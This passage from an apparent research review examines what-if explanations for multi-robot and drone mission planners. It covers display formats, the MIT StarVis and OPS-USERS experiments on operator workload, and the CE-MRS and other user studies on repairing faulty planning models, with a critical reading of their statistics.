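They also saw code that ran without errors but was completely wrong, for instance because a name did not match. Such errors are hard to notice. If a constraint refers to "Ambulance 1" but the vehicle is named "ambulance-1" in the planning model, the constraint may apply to nothing. The solver would then return the old plan, and the operator would read that sending the ambulance to the bomb causes no delay.

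*TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) combines a language model with a logic-based program that produces provably correct explanations of course schedules. The proof applies only to the question that reaches the logic program, so if the language model misinterprets the student's question, the student gets a provably correct answer to a different one.

One remedy is to restate the question before answering it. In Fouilhé and colleagues' interface, a user who asks to deliver package 2 before package 0 can see the system's interpretation as an unambiguous sentence: package 0 does not go to its destination until package 2 has reached its own. The restatement should be based on the constraint the system generated, not on the user's sentence. If a language model only rephrases the question, its paraphrase can be accurate even when the code for the constraint is wrong. For common constraints, filling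 in a fixed sentence pattern from the constraint would avoid this risk.

The program can also check that the new plan does what the operator asked. If the operator asked for the ambulance to defuse the bomb, the new plan must show the ambulance at the bomb, and the display can highlight that line. Similarly, if the operator gave an ambiguous time, including the actual date or minute in the answer shows how the program interpreted it.

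For instructions about places and objects, a picture may be clearer than a sentence. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator of several robot arms who looks at an object, points and says "move this to the left bin". Before anything moves, a headset could show which object, arm and path the system has inferred. The paper proposes this design but does not test it with users.

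### Text, tables, timelines and maps

For the two robots and three tasks, the shortest possible answer is a sentence: "If B does task 1, the mission takes 11 minutes instead of 9." This is enough for an operator who only wants to know whether the idea is worth pursuing. It gives no hint of where the two minutes come from. A table of start and end times does:

| Robot | Original plan (minutes) | If B does task 1 (minutes) |
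|---|---|---|
| A | Task 1 (0–4), task 3 (4–9) | Task 2 (0–6), task 3 (6–11) |
| B | Task 2 (0–5) | Task 1 (0–7) |

The operator can now see that A finishes last, although the question was about B. The table can also be drawn as a paired timeline, with two sets of bars on the same time scale. This makes gaps and delays easy to spot, including the four minutes that B spends idle at the end. With a hundred robots, neither format works unless the program hides the rows that stay the same.

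Timelines do not show where the robots are. A map with the old and new routes would show that a detour leads past a blocked road, but it shows little about timing. If two routes cross on the map, the robots may nearly collide or may pass the same corner twenty minutes apart. An answer about a whole team's plan will often need a map and a timeline together, with the robots whose plans changed marked in the same colour on both.

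There is little evidence on which format operators prefer. When Haid and colleagues asked 34 people which style of explanation most helped them understand the shift planner, 47% chose visualisations, 26% interactive explanations, 15% text and 12% contrastive explanations. The low score for contrastive explanations is weak evidence against them, because the what-if page was visual, interactive and contrastive at once, and people could choose only one label. Respondents were also judging their understanding of the system in general, rather than of a particular decision.

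Mixed reality places a miniature of the site in the operator's room, where the operator can walk around it and set goals by hand. In *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026), 18 pairs of people used such a display to search an office and a hospital with three simulated robots. In one condition, both partners stood around the same miniature, and in the other, each had a private copy in a separate room. The pairs found about four of the ten hidden tags in ten minutes in both conditions. They rated collaboration clearly higher with the shared miniature, but they could talk to each other only in that condition, which may explain much of the difference.

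The experiment did not include an ordinary screen, so it cannot show whether a headset is better than one. Grubert and colleagues accept that conventional displays can do some of what a headset does. They think a headset helps most when someone has to judge a plan against real surroundings, as when a nurse checks whether a robot arm will pass too close to a patient's face. A map on a screen may work just as well for an operator whose drones are several kilometres away.

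### When fuller explanations overload the operator

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tests how much explanation people can absorb while watching several drones. The interface shows four search drones on a map, with video from each at the side. When a drone changes its behaviour, for example by flying lower because of mist, an explanation appears without anyone asking.

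In a first round, 26 students reviewed recorded missions, and 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then shortened the explanations to a brief label beside each drone, giving the event and the reaction to it. They showed a larger box with video frames and further details only when the drone's decision was uncertain.

Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five recordings of the new version, each about 90 seconds long, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the recordings, one drone correctly detected a person while another wrongly reported mist. Among the online workers, 64% of those given minimal explanations noticed both events and understood the drones' reactions, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. Only a quarter of those given detailed explanations realised that the drone had switched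 from searching to tracking the person.

The difference is in a plausible direction but small, amounting to two or three people if the workers were spread evenly over the recordings. Shorter text helps, but the number of things that happen together seems to matter more. On a scale to 100, the median workload rating was 86 with minimal explanations of two events and 84.5 with detailed ones, but 66 and 72.5 in the two recordings with a single event. The most common complaint, made 22 times, was that things happened too fast. Eight comments mentioned too much information at once.

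People were also poor at noticing when a drone was wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. The online workers answered 23% of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which a drone reacted properly to real mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to trust the drones. Every recording included some form of explanation, so their experiment cannot establish whether people would have trusted the drones less without one.

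They recommend showing what people need to check a claim, such as the relevant video frame, next to the claim. For a what-if answer, that would mean showing the robot's assumed speed or capacity. They also suggest limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported four details on average. That number partly reflects what the questionnaire covered, so it is a rough guide at best. Four pieces would still cover the essentials of a what-if answer: which task moves, which robot takes it, when the mission would end, and which other task would be late.

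## Do what-if displays help during a mission?

An operator who checks a plan before the robots leave has time to read an answer twice, but once the mission is under way, the robots keep moving while the operator reads. Even a correct answer can then do harm if it takes too long to understand. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the earliest direct tests of what-if displays under these conditions, in a series of experiments between about 2005 and 2011. The experiments are old and small, and all the vehicles were simulated, but the researchers measured how the missions turned out, which cannot be inferred from ratings of trust or satisfaction.

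### Advice that kept operators busy

In the first experiment, each participant supervised four drones that attacked air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the participant had to arm and fire their weapons at scheduled times, route them around new threats, assign new targets and answer questions in a chat window. When two drones needed attention at the same time, the participant could ask a simulated commander to postpone one target. The commander almost always approved a request made 15 minutes ahead and never approved one made at the last moment. Participants learned the length of a delay only after approval, and a delay could cause a new clash or make the drone late for its remaining targets.

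Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested four displays on 12 people, three per display. They sought people with drone, military or pilot experience. The plainest display was a table of upcoming events, and the second was a colour-coded timeline of the next 15 minutes. The third added automated advice to the timeline, highlighting periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommending which target to postpone. With the fourth and most automated display, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator stopped them within 30 seconds. Each participant completed two 30-minute missions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

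The four groups did about equally well with 7 events, but with 13, the group that received advice scored lowest. In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee report p = 0.027 for the comparison between this group and the one with the plain timeline. If the advice made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 3 times in 100. But the comparison included only six people, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

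Delay requests were part of the problem. In *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010), people with the advice made more than twice as many requests, on average, as people with no automated support. Some kept asking for one particular delay until they got it, and neglected drones that needed immediate attention.

The display's design encouraged this. It highlighted a clash 12 minutes away as strongly as one 2 minutes away, although the software's predictions were much more reliable for the first 5 minutes of the 15-minute forecast than for the last 5. It also did not show how a delay would affect the rest of the schedule. An operator could follow the advice, remove one clash and create another, which the display would then highlight.

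Cummings and Mitchell also describe how two overloaded participants coped. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four at once, left one circling over a target for nearly five minutes, and missed six. Two people are weak evidence, but operators who had less to look at also did better in the next experiment.

### A what-if answer drawn as triangles

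The researchers concluded that operators needed to see the consequences of a delay before requesting it. They toned down the highlighting, added a bar that showed the chance of approval as low, medium or high, and built a what-if display called StarVis. *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes StarVis in detail.

Each drone has its own StarVis, a grey rectangle that stays plain unless the software detects a problem in the next 15 minutes. If it does, a grey triangle grows out of the rectangle. Triangles on the left represent targets that the drone will reach too late, and triangles on the right represent targets whose times clash with another drone's. Triangles at the top are for high-priority targets, those at the side for medium-priority targets, and those at the bottom for low-priority targets. A triangle is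 taller when more targets are affected, so an operator can glance at the four drones' shapes and see which drone has the most problems.

Beside each shape is a list of the affected targets, with a box to tick for each. Ticking a box amounts to asking, "If I request a delay for this target and get it, what will happen to the schedule?" Yellow triangles then appear for new problems, and triangles split between grey and yellow mark existing problems that would remain. In the researchers' example, the operator ticks target 11, which has medium priority:

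| Problem | Targets affected now | Targets affected after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrival, high priority | 0 | 1 |
| Late arrival, low priority | 1 | 1 |
| Clash, medium priority | 1 | 1 |
| Clash, low priority | 2 | 1 |

The delay would remove one low-priority clash but make the drone late for a high-priority target. This is a bad trade because a late drone misses its target unless somebody acts, whereas a clash only makes the operator busy. The operator learns this before requesting the delay, without typing a question or reading a sentence. StarVis does not explain why the drone would be late, but an operator who is only deciding whether to request the delay may not need to know.

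### Effects on one drone or on all four

StarVis has two versions, which look the same until the operator ticks a box. In the one-drone version, ticking a target for a drone shows the effects on that drone alone. The operator can tick one target for each drone, so if drones 2 and 4 clash, the operator can compare delaying one with delaying the other, side by side.

The team-wide version lists all the affected targets together, and ticking one can make triangles appear on all four shapes. The operator can tick several targets to see the combined effect of several delays. But the display adds the delays together, so it cannot show two alternatives side by side. The result can also depend on which delay the operator requests first.

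The researchers did not predict whether one-drone or team-wide answers would lead to better decisions. A team-wide answer contains more of what matters to the mission, which could improve decisions, but they thought it might also lead people to spend too long perfecting one decision. They thought a one-drone answer might hide knock-on effects.

Fifteen students and young professionals took part, none of them with military experience. Five used the one-drone version, five the team-wide version and five the timeline alone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, everyone flew one mission with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The table gives the p-values for each pair of groups, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a real difference:

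| Groups compared | Mission score | Score without the penalty for delay requests | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-drone version and timeline alone | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.004 |
| One-drone version and team-wide version | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Team-wide version and timeline alone | 0.903 | 0.482 | 0.775 |

People with the one-drone what-if display did better than both other groups on all three measures. Those with the team-wide version did no better than people who had no what-if display.

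The gap in situation awareness came mainly from the busier mission. When there were 13 events instead of 7, awareness dropped sharply in the other two groups but stayed about the same in the one-drone group. Nobody in the one-drone group fired on a target the commander had ordered them to spare. People in both other groups did, but too rarely for the difference to be statistically significant.

StarVis did not seem to add to the workload. All three groups took about equally long to answer chat questions, which the researchers used as a sign of spare attention. People with the one-drone version rated their workload lower than people with the team-wide version did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

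Mouse clicks suggest that the problem with the team-wide version was repeated toggling. Its users often ticked a box, unticked it and ticked it again to compare the schedule with and without the delay. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee report an average of 18.2 toggles with the team-wide version and 8.7 with the one-drone version. The 2010 paper describes toggling as exclusive to the team-wide version. The figure of 8.7 contradicts this, but the team-wide group clearly toggled more.

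The researchers' explanation is that one tick could change all four shapes, and the operator then had to combine them mentally to judge a single request. The one-drone version gave less information, but it quickly gave enough for a reasonable decision. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang later found that longer explanations of drones' behaviour went with poorer understanding, which is consistent with this explanation.

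### What five people per group can show

Each participant used only one display, so a group's average depends on its members' skill as well as on the display. With five people in a group, one unusually good operator can raise the average a lot. Only a large difference can reach significance in a study this small, so significant results from small studies tend to overstate the size of the difference. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size.

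Another doubt is that the scoring could have favoured StarVis, which the researchers built partly to discourage excessive delay requests. The software deducted 5 points for every request, whether or not the commander approved it. A target was worth between 22.5 and 67.5 points, so 20 requests lost more points than the most valuable target earned. The researchers penalised requests because constant requests would clog communications in a real operation.

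Brzezinski and Cummings also calculated the score without the penalty, and the pattern is the same, as the middle column of the table shows. The evidence that the one-drone version beats a plain timeline is weaker, though, with p rising from 0.009 to 0.028. The penalty cannot have made much difference, because the number of delay requests did not differ significantly between the three displays. There is therefore also little support for the 2010 paper's statement that people with the one-drone version requested fewer delays.

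The situation-awareness result adds less than it seems to, because the awareness score was largely a measure of mission performance. The researchers based it on operators' behavior and did not ask them what they knew. They counted how often drones flew into threat areas without the operator reacting, how long drones circled over missed targets, how many targets the operator missed through inattention, and how many unexpected events the operator handled correctly. Unsurprisingly, the awareness and mission scores had a correlation of 0.83.

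It is also uncertain how much the what-if boxes themselves contributed. The best performer in the experiment had the one-drone version but reported hardly using it, explaining, "I did the same things it did in my head." Another participant found StarVis useful only for spotting late arrivals, which the grey triangles show without the user ticking any boxes.

The team-wide version had exactly the same grey triangles, but its users gained nothing. The triangles can therefore explain the benefit only if using the team-wide boxes hindered people as much as the triangles helped them. A fourth group with grey triangles and no boxes would have settled this.

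The triangles for late arrivals were probably more useful than those for clashes. Among people with the one-drone version or the timeline alone, those who prevented more late arrivals tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.7. With the team-wide version, the correlation was only 0.1, which suggests that its users had no consistent strategy.

The researchers therefore tried a simpler display, BarVis, which shows present and projected late arrivals as bars and leaves out clashes. Cummings and Brzezinski report that in a further experiment, the one-drone version of StarVis still did better. Information about clashes must have had some value, even though people who concentrated on clashes tended to do worse.

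### When a local answer would mislead

Cummings and Brzezinski tentatively recommend that displays for urgent decisions cover only part of the mission. Their experiment supports this for missions like the one they simulated, but there are two reasons to be cautious about applying it to other robot teams.

First, the two versions differed in more than scope, since only the one-drone version let people compare alternatives side by side. The toggling suggests that people badly wanted to compare them. A team-wide display that put the old and new schedules next to each other might have done much better.

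Second, each of the four drones had its own targets, and none had to wait for another to finish. The drones affected each other mainly by needing the operator at the same time, which was the less serious kind of problem. An answer about one drone therefore left out little that mattered.

In a team that shares its tasks, a what-if display limited to one robot could leave out the most important effect of a change. When the operator of the two robots asked about giving task 1 to robot B, the two-minute delay came from robot A, so a display limited to B would have made the change look harmless.

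A program could work out the effects on the whole team but show only the new finishing time and the robot that causes the delay, as in "Mission ends 2 minutes later because of A." This would be about as quick to read as one StarVis shape. The MIT researchers did not test such a summary, so its benefit under time pressure is a reasonable guess.

### Trying out tasks while the vehicles bid

The vehicles in the researchers' next system, OPS-USERS, cooperate more. Cummings, How and colleagues describe a simulated mission in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. A helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone work together to search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones.

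The vehicles divide the tasks by auction. Each vehicle selects the tasks that would add most to the value of its own plan, and bids the amount that each would add. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The vehicles then choose again, and repeat this until no two claim the same task. To bid, a vehicle needs only the others' bids, not their positions or planned routes. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction takes less than a second.

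In OPS-USERS, the operator chooses the team's tasks, and the vehicles divide them up. A what-if query is therefore "What if the team also did this task?" rather than "What if the boat did it?" The ground station runs its own central copy of the planner to answer the query before the vehicles receive any orders. The vehicles may later swap tasks without the operator's approval, so the answer is more reliable about which tasks will get done than about which vehicle will do them.

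Operators make these queries in the schedule comparison tool. It displays three shapes side by side: the current plan in grey, the planner's new proposal in green, and a working plan in blue, which starts as a copy of the proposal. The top of each shape shows how much of the area the team would search. Below it, three bars show what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan includes. More colour in a shape means a better plan.

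To try a change, the operator drags an omitted task into a large triangle in the middle. The planner computes a new working plan, and the blue shape changes to match. If the vehicles lack the time or fuel, or if more important tasks take precedence, the dragged task pops back out. The operator can repeat this with other tasks, then accept the working plan or keep the current one.

The tool avoids two weaknesses of StarVis. It shows the old and new plans side by side, so operators don't have to toggle between them, and it summarizes the whole team in one shape instead of four. But a task that pops out looks the same whatever the reason, so an operator can't tell from this whether to free up fuel or change a priority. The shapes also don't show which other tasks the planner moved or dropped to make room.

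### How often people changed the plan

The MIT researchers used this tool to study how often operators should replan. In three 10-minute sessions, 31 people received a prompt to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen results. People who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and reduced the vehicles' performance.

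This matters for what-if queries because using the comparison tool takes attention away from the map. In this experiment, the map and the tool shared one screen, so operators could not watch the vehicles while trying out tasks.

Only 9 of the 31 participants consistently looked at new plans when prompted. On average, these nine disagreed with about 30% of the planner's proposals and used what-if queries to make slightly different plans. That percentage is the closest the published results come to measuring how often people used the queries. It counts only plans that people changed, so it omits queries that led them to keep the planner's proposal, which may be just as valuable.

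Cummings, How and colleagues compared the nine with one person who played a perfectly obedient operator, accepting every proposal and adding no search tasks. The comparison was meant to show what the planner would achieve with almost no human judgement:

| Result | Nine collaborating operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More at all three prompting rates, by up to 50% |
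| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no clear difference at 120 seconds |
| Tracking of known targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

Human judgement helped with finding targets, because it is useful to guess where a target may be hiding or when to search an area again. It did not help with tracking, which depends on fast calculation. The nine participants were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance dropped in earlier studies.

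The experiment does not show that the what-if queries caused the 50% improvement. The nine operators could also create search tasks directly on the map, which the obedient operator never did, and this alone may account for many of the extra targets. The researchers also chose these nine after the experiment, partly because they had followed instructions, and already knew that the nine had performed better than the other 22. The figure therefore describes what the best third of operators added to the planner using all the tools they had. Isolating the effect of the queries would require a group that could create search tasks but could not try out plans, and the experiment had no such group.

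The results also do not show whether people who made more queries did better. Someone who makes many queries may be exploring sensibly, or may be struggling because the planner's answers repeatedly fail to address their questions.

### When the planner has different priorities

Surveys taken after the replanning experiment provide some evidence of such struggles. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of participants expressed frustration with the planner. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

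Clare argues that this mismatch makes what-if queries slow. Suppose the operator cares most about searching new ground, but the planner gives more weight to tracking known targets. The operator drags in a search task, and the planner rearranges the rest using its own weights. The operator dislikes the result, drags in another task and looks again. Telling the planner once that searching now matters most could be quicker.

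To test this, Clare gave 30 people one of three versions of the comparison tool. Ten people could not change the planner's priorities, ten could select one of five, such as covering ground, tracking targets or saving fuel, and ten could select any combination of the five. Everyone could try out individual tasks by dragging them. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, one with orders that changed every five minutes.

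Giving people control over the priorities did not shorten replanning. The three groups spent about the same time per visit in the comparison tool on average, were about equally busy, and did not differ significantly in the main mission results. People who could combine priorities did better on some narrower measures. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than people with fixed priorities, and rated their own performance and confidence highest of the three groups.

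In the mission with changing orders, people who had to select a single priority found targets faster at the start, when finding targets was the main aim. They found an average of 7.0 of the 10 targets in the first five minutes, compared with 5.8 and 5.9 in the other groups. But three of them destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, and nobody else did. They also changed the priorities an average of 28 times per mission, more than twice as often as people who could combine them, because they could set only one at a time.

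Clare ran about 36 statistical tests and points out that roughly two would look significant by chance. Under a stricter standard that allows for this, the higher ratings of performance and confidence are still significant, but the faster target finding and the more accurate answers are not.

The thesis also relates the number of priority changes to mission results, which is the closest available substitute for data on what-if queries. In Clare's statistical model, each additional change during a mission was associated with 1.2 percentage points more ground covered, but an increase of one in the average number of changes per visit to the tool was associated with 38 percentage points less. For a given number of changes per visit, a higher total means more visits, so frequent short visits were associated with more ground covered than long sessions of adjustment. Clare suggests that people who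 made fewer changes per visit had more time to watch the map.

These are correlations, so better operators may have needed fewer attempts at each visit. They also concern the planner's priorities and may not hold for what-if queries about single tasks. Still, they agree with the StarVis result that people do better when they look only briefly at the alternatives.

Operators with some freedom in how they work may be able to manage their workload without help. In a later experiment with several unmanned vehicles, reported in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings found that operators kept their workload manageable by adjusting how they switched between tasks.

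## Do what-if explanations help operators repair a faulty plan?

The MIT experiments tested whether operators ended up with better plans. When the planning model contains a mistake, the operator must instead notice that something is wrong, then find and correct the wrong entry, preferably before the robots leave. The main evidence on this comes from CE-MRS, which Schneider and colleagues tested on teams of four robots with seven tasks.

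### What the planner works from

In CE-MRS, a bad plan can come from a mistake in a robot's traits (its capacity and equipment), its speed, a task's requirements or the order of the tasks.

The planner is ITAGS, which Neville, Messing and colleagues (2021) introduced in *An Interleaved Approach to Trait-Based Task Allocation and Scheduling*. ITAGS treats traits as numbers and adds them up when robots share a task, so two fire trucks that carry 1,500 pounds each count as 3,000 pounds. It starts with no robot assigned to anything and adds one robot to one task at a time. For each allocation it considers, it calculates how much is still missing:

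shortfall = (sum of all unmet requirements) / (sum of all requirements).

A surplus on one task does not make up for a gap on another. ITAGS also has a scheduler work out the makespan C for the allocation so far, and places it between two extremes:

schedule score = (C − C_best) / (C_worst − C_best).

C_best ignores the limits that the allocation and routes impose. C_worst assumes that the robots do every task one after another and always drive the longest possible route. ITAGS continues from the allocation with the lowest weighted average of the two numbers, and stops at the first allocation it reaches that has no shortfall and a workable schedule. A faster plan may exist, so an operator who proposes one has not necessarily found an error in the planning model.

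Suppose someone typed the ambulance's capacity as 250 pounds instead of 2,500. The camp needs 2,000 pounds, so the ambulance alone would leave 1,750 unmet. ITAGS might send both fire trucks, which have robotic arms and enough combined capacity. The ambulance can still do the rescues, which need 200 pounds at most. The plan is feasible, but it uses two vehicles for a job that one could do.

### From a question to an explanation

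An operator who finds this odd can ask, "Why isn't the ambulance setting up the camp?" CE-MRS turns the question into a new allocation, A′, which assigns the camp setup to the ambulance instead of the fire trucks. It then derives the schedule σ′ and the routes M′ from A′, and compares ⟨A′, σ′, M′⟩ with the original plan.

In this case the new allocation cannot work because the ambulance seems too weak. The explanation lists the ambulance's capacity as 250 pounds and the camp's need as 2,000. An operator who knows the vehicle will notice that the capacity should be 2,500 pounds.

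If the model had the right capacity but the wrong speed, listing the ambulance at 0.8 metres per second instead of 8, the ambulance could still set up the camp, but very late. The explanation would then draw on the schedule and the routes, and might include the long drive and the delayed rescues. To keep the text short, CE-MRS leaves out differences of less than 10%. If the operator's change made one robot's drive 3% longer and another's 40% longer, only the second would appear. This spares the operator some minor details, but it hides larger differences on long jobs, such as an extra nine minutes on a 100-minute drive.

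The interface has two panels that together let people examine the plan, ask about a different allocation, read the explanation and correct the planning model.

### How many errors people fixed

Twenty-two people took part. Eleven used CE-MRS, and 11 used a baseline with explanations from CMAoE, the optimisation method of Zehtabi and colleagues. Everyone worked through six scenarios. The researchers had planted five errors in the planning model for each of four scenarios, and the other two had no errors. Participants first judged, without any explanation, whether the model was correct. Those who thought it was could move on, and the others could ask questions and make corrections.

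| Result | CE-MRS | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Needless corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Right judgements before explanations | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Right judgements at the end | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Faulty scenarios that still held an error at the end | 75% | 100% |

Each group had 11 people, and each person had 20 errors to fix, for 220 possible fixes per group. The CE-MRS group made 138 of them and the baseline group made 65. The needless corrections also matter, because changing a correct entry adds an error to the model. People in the baseline group apparently guessed a lot.

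Part of the gap could have arisen before anyone read an explanation. The baseline group got 20 of its 66 first judgements wrong and the CE-MRS group got 15 wrong, and people who judged a faulty model to be sound could skip the repair. If the five extra mistakes were all about faulty models, they would have kept the baseline group from fixing 25 errors. That is about a third of the difference of 73, so most of the gap would remain.

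The two groups did not differ significantly on errors in the robots' speeds. Just 2 of the 20 planted errors were of this kind, so each group had only 22 chances to fix one. A real difference could easily go unnoticed in so few attempts.

The paper reports 22 participants, but its gender counts add up to 27. The reported percentages fit two groups of 11 very well, so the results probably come from 22 people. The higher count may be a typing error, or it may include five people whom the researchers left out of the analysis.

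### Why people stopped too early

The 77.3% and 18.2% figures measure different things, so the drop between them is not evidence that explanations harmed people's judgement. Before the explanations, a person needed to notice only one of five errors to judge a faulty model correctly. Somebody who called every model faulty would have been right in four of the six scenarios (66.7%), and the baseline group barely beat that. At the end, a person who believed the repair was complete was right only if they had found all five errors and added no new ones. The first figure also covers all six scenarios, while the second probably covers only the four that began with errors.

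In the baseline group, all 44 faulty models still contained an error at the end, so "faulty" was always the right answer. If the 22.7% refers to these models, people gave that answer for 10 of them and believed the other 34 were now correct.

CE-MRS users left errors in 33 of their 44 models, and 8 of their final judgements were right. They therefore recognised at most eight of the faulty models and wrongly accepted between 25 and 33, against 34 in the baseline group. They removed far more errors than the baseline group, but they may have been almost as ready to send out a team with a faulty model. They must also have doubted at least three of the 11 models they had completely repaired.

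The 11 complete repairs account for 55 of the 138 fixes. That leaves 83 fixes in the other 33 scenarios, or about two and a half of the five errors in each. Operators may have stopped halfway because each repair makes the plan look more normal. They ask about things that look odd, and after two or three corrections nothing may look odd, even though the model still contains a wrong figure. Real planning models may contain one error more often than five, in which case stopping too early would be less of a problem but the first error would be harder to notice.

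### Was it the comparison, or the figures?

Schneider and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their experiment shows that CE-MRS beats the baseline, but not whether the baseline is better than no explanation. It could even be worse, because people who are told only that a change is impossible learn that something may be wrong but not where, which can easily lead to needless corrections.

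The explanations also differed in content. When an error made the operator's alternative impossible, the CE-MRS text showed the faulty value, while the baseline could report only that the alternative would not run. An operator who sees a faulty value such as "250 pounds" can correct it, and may hardly need the comparison between two plans to do so. A plain list of the figures behind each assignment might have worked as well.

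The result for speed errors would fit this account. When a speed is wrong, the alternative is usually still possible, so the baseline can also compare two complete plans, and CE-MRS loses much of its advantage. Each group had only 22 chances, though, so this is weak evidence at most.

One argument for CE-MRS is that a what-if query selects which figures to show. Four robots and seven tasks already involve dozens of figures, and a question about the ambulance and the camp narrows them down to a few. The experiment did not isolate the effect of this selection, which should be more useful for larger teams.

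### What happens without any explanation

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) did include participants who received no explanation. The study concerned a single robot that delivers a package in a building and has to balance travel time, the risk of collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In about half of the cases, the robot had planned with priorities that did not match the participant's prices. This too is an error in the planning model, because the planner pursued the wrong goal.

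All 99 people saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw one to three alternative routes, with an explanation of what each would improve and what it would make worse. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher for those who saw the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

Odds exaggerate the difference for most readers, and the paper itself slips into calling people "3.8 times more likely to be correct". For a typical participant, its statistical model implies these chances of a right answer:

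| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the user's | 44% | 75% |

Without help, people missed more than half of the badly chosen routes, and they were no less confident about those than about the good ones. Explanations helped with both kinds of route.

This evidence is stronger than the CE-MRS study's, but it comes from an easier task. The program chose the alternatives, whereas an operator who asks what-if queries has to think of them first. Each alternative was the best route the program could find that improved on one of the three concerns. Participants could work out its cost from their own price list, and if it was lower than the cost of the robot's route, they knew the robot's plan was bad. They also only had to recognise a bad plan, not repair the priorities behind it.

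Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. In two of six scenarios, people given full explanations were less inclined than people given none to believe that the system had done the right thing. The system was behaving as intended, so the extra text had raised unfounded doubts. An operator whose planning model is correct could come to doubt it in the same way, and would then probably make needless corrections.

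### When a rule is missing

A planning model can also lack a rule that everybody takes for granted. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) tested a program that schedules home appliances to save on electricity. The researchers had left out the rule that the dryer runs after the washing machine, partly for simplicity and partly to reduce computing time, so the planner could schedule the dryer first.

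Of the 128 participants, 63 could ask what would happen if an appliance ran at other times, and 65 saw only the recommended schedule. In written comments, those who saw only the schedule questioned the timing of individual tasks six times for one household and 13 times for the other. Those who could ask made fewer comments about timing, six and three, and most of these concerned the washer and the dryer. Being able to ask may have settled their doubts about cost and made the real flaw easier to notice. But nine comments are very little evidence, and the flaw was also visible in the schedule alone.

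A what-if query can supply a rule missing from the planning model. Liu and colleagues point out that users who prefer the alternative plan may decide to keep the constraint they added. An operator who asks, "What if no truck used the river road?" and remembers that the road is closed can save that constraint in the model. The next plan will avoid the road without the operator having to ask again.

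### Narrowing down the wrong entry

An explanation can describe how two plans differ, or it can identify the part of the planning model that causes the difference. Krarup, Coles and colleagues illustrate this in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* with an example in which the planner picks truck 1 for a delivery and the user asks about truck 2. "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" describes the difference, which is caused by a weight limit on a bridge that truck 2 may not cross. An operator who hears only about the longer route has no reason to check whether the weight limit is out of date.

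Their method finds causes by relaxing the planning model one piece at a time. It removes a condition or a duration, plans again both with and without the user's change, and looks at whether the gap between the two plans has closed:

convergence = 1 − (gap after the removal) / (original gap).

A value of 1 means the removed piece accounts for the whole gap. A second measure, perturbation, is how much the removal changes the original plan's makespan, divided by that makespan.

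The two robots with three tasks can show what this would do for an operator. The best plan took 9 minutes, and the best plan with robot B on task 1 took 11. Setting each of the six task times to zero in turn gives:

| Time set to zero | Best plan (minutes) | Best plan with B on task 1 (minutes) | Gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on task 1 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| A on task 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A on task 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
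| B on task 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B on task 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B on task 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Three entries close the gap, so an operator who finds the two-minute delay suspicious could start by checking those. Krarup, Coles and colleagues consider a cause better for an explanation if it disturbs the original plan less. By that standard, the two times for task 2 are the better causes, with a perturbation of 22% against 44% for B's time on task 1. This preference could mislead an operator who is looking for errors, because it would rank B's time on task 1 last, and that was the wrong entry in the earlier example of a mistyped figure.

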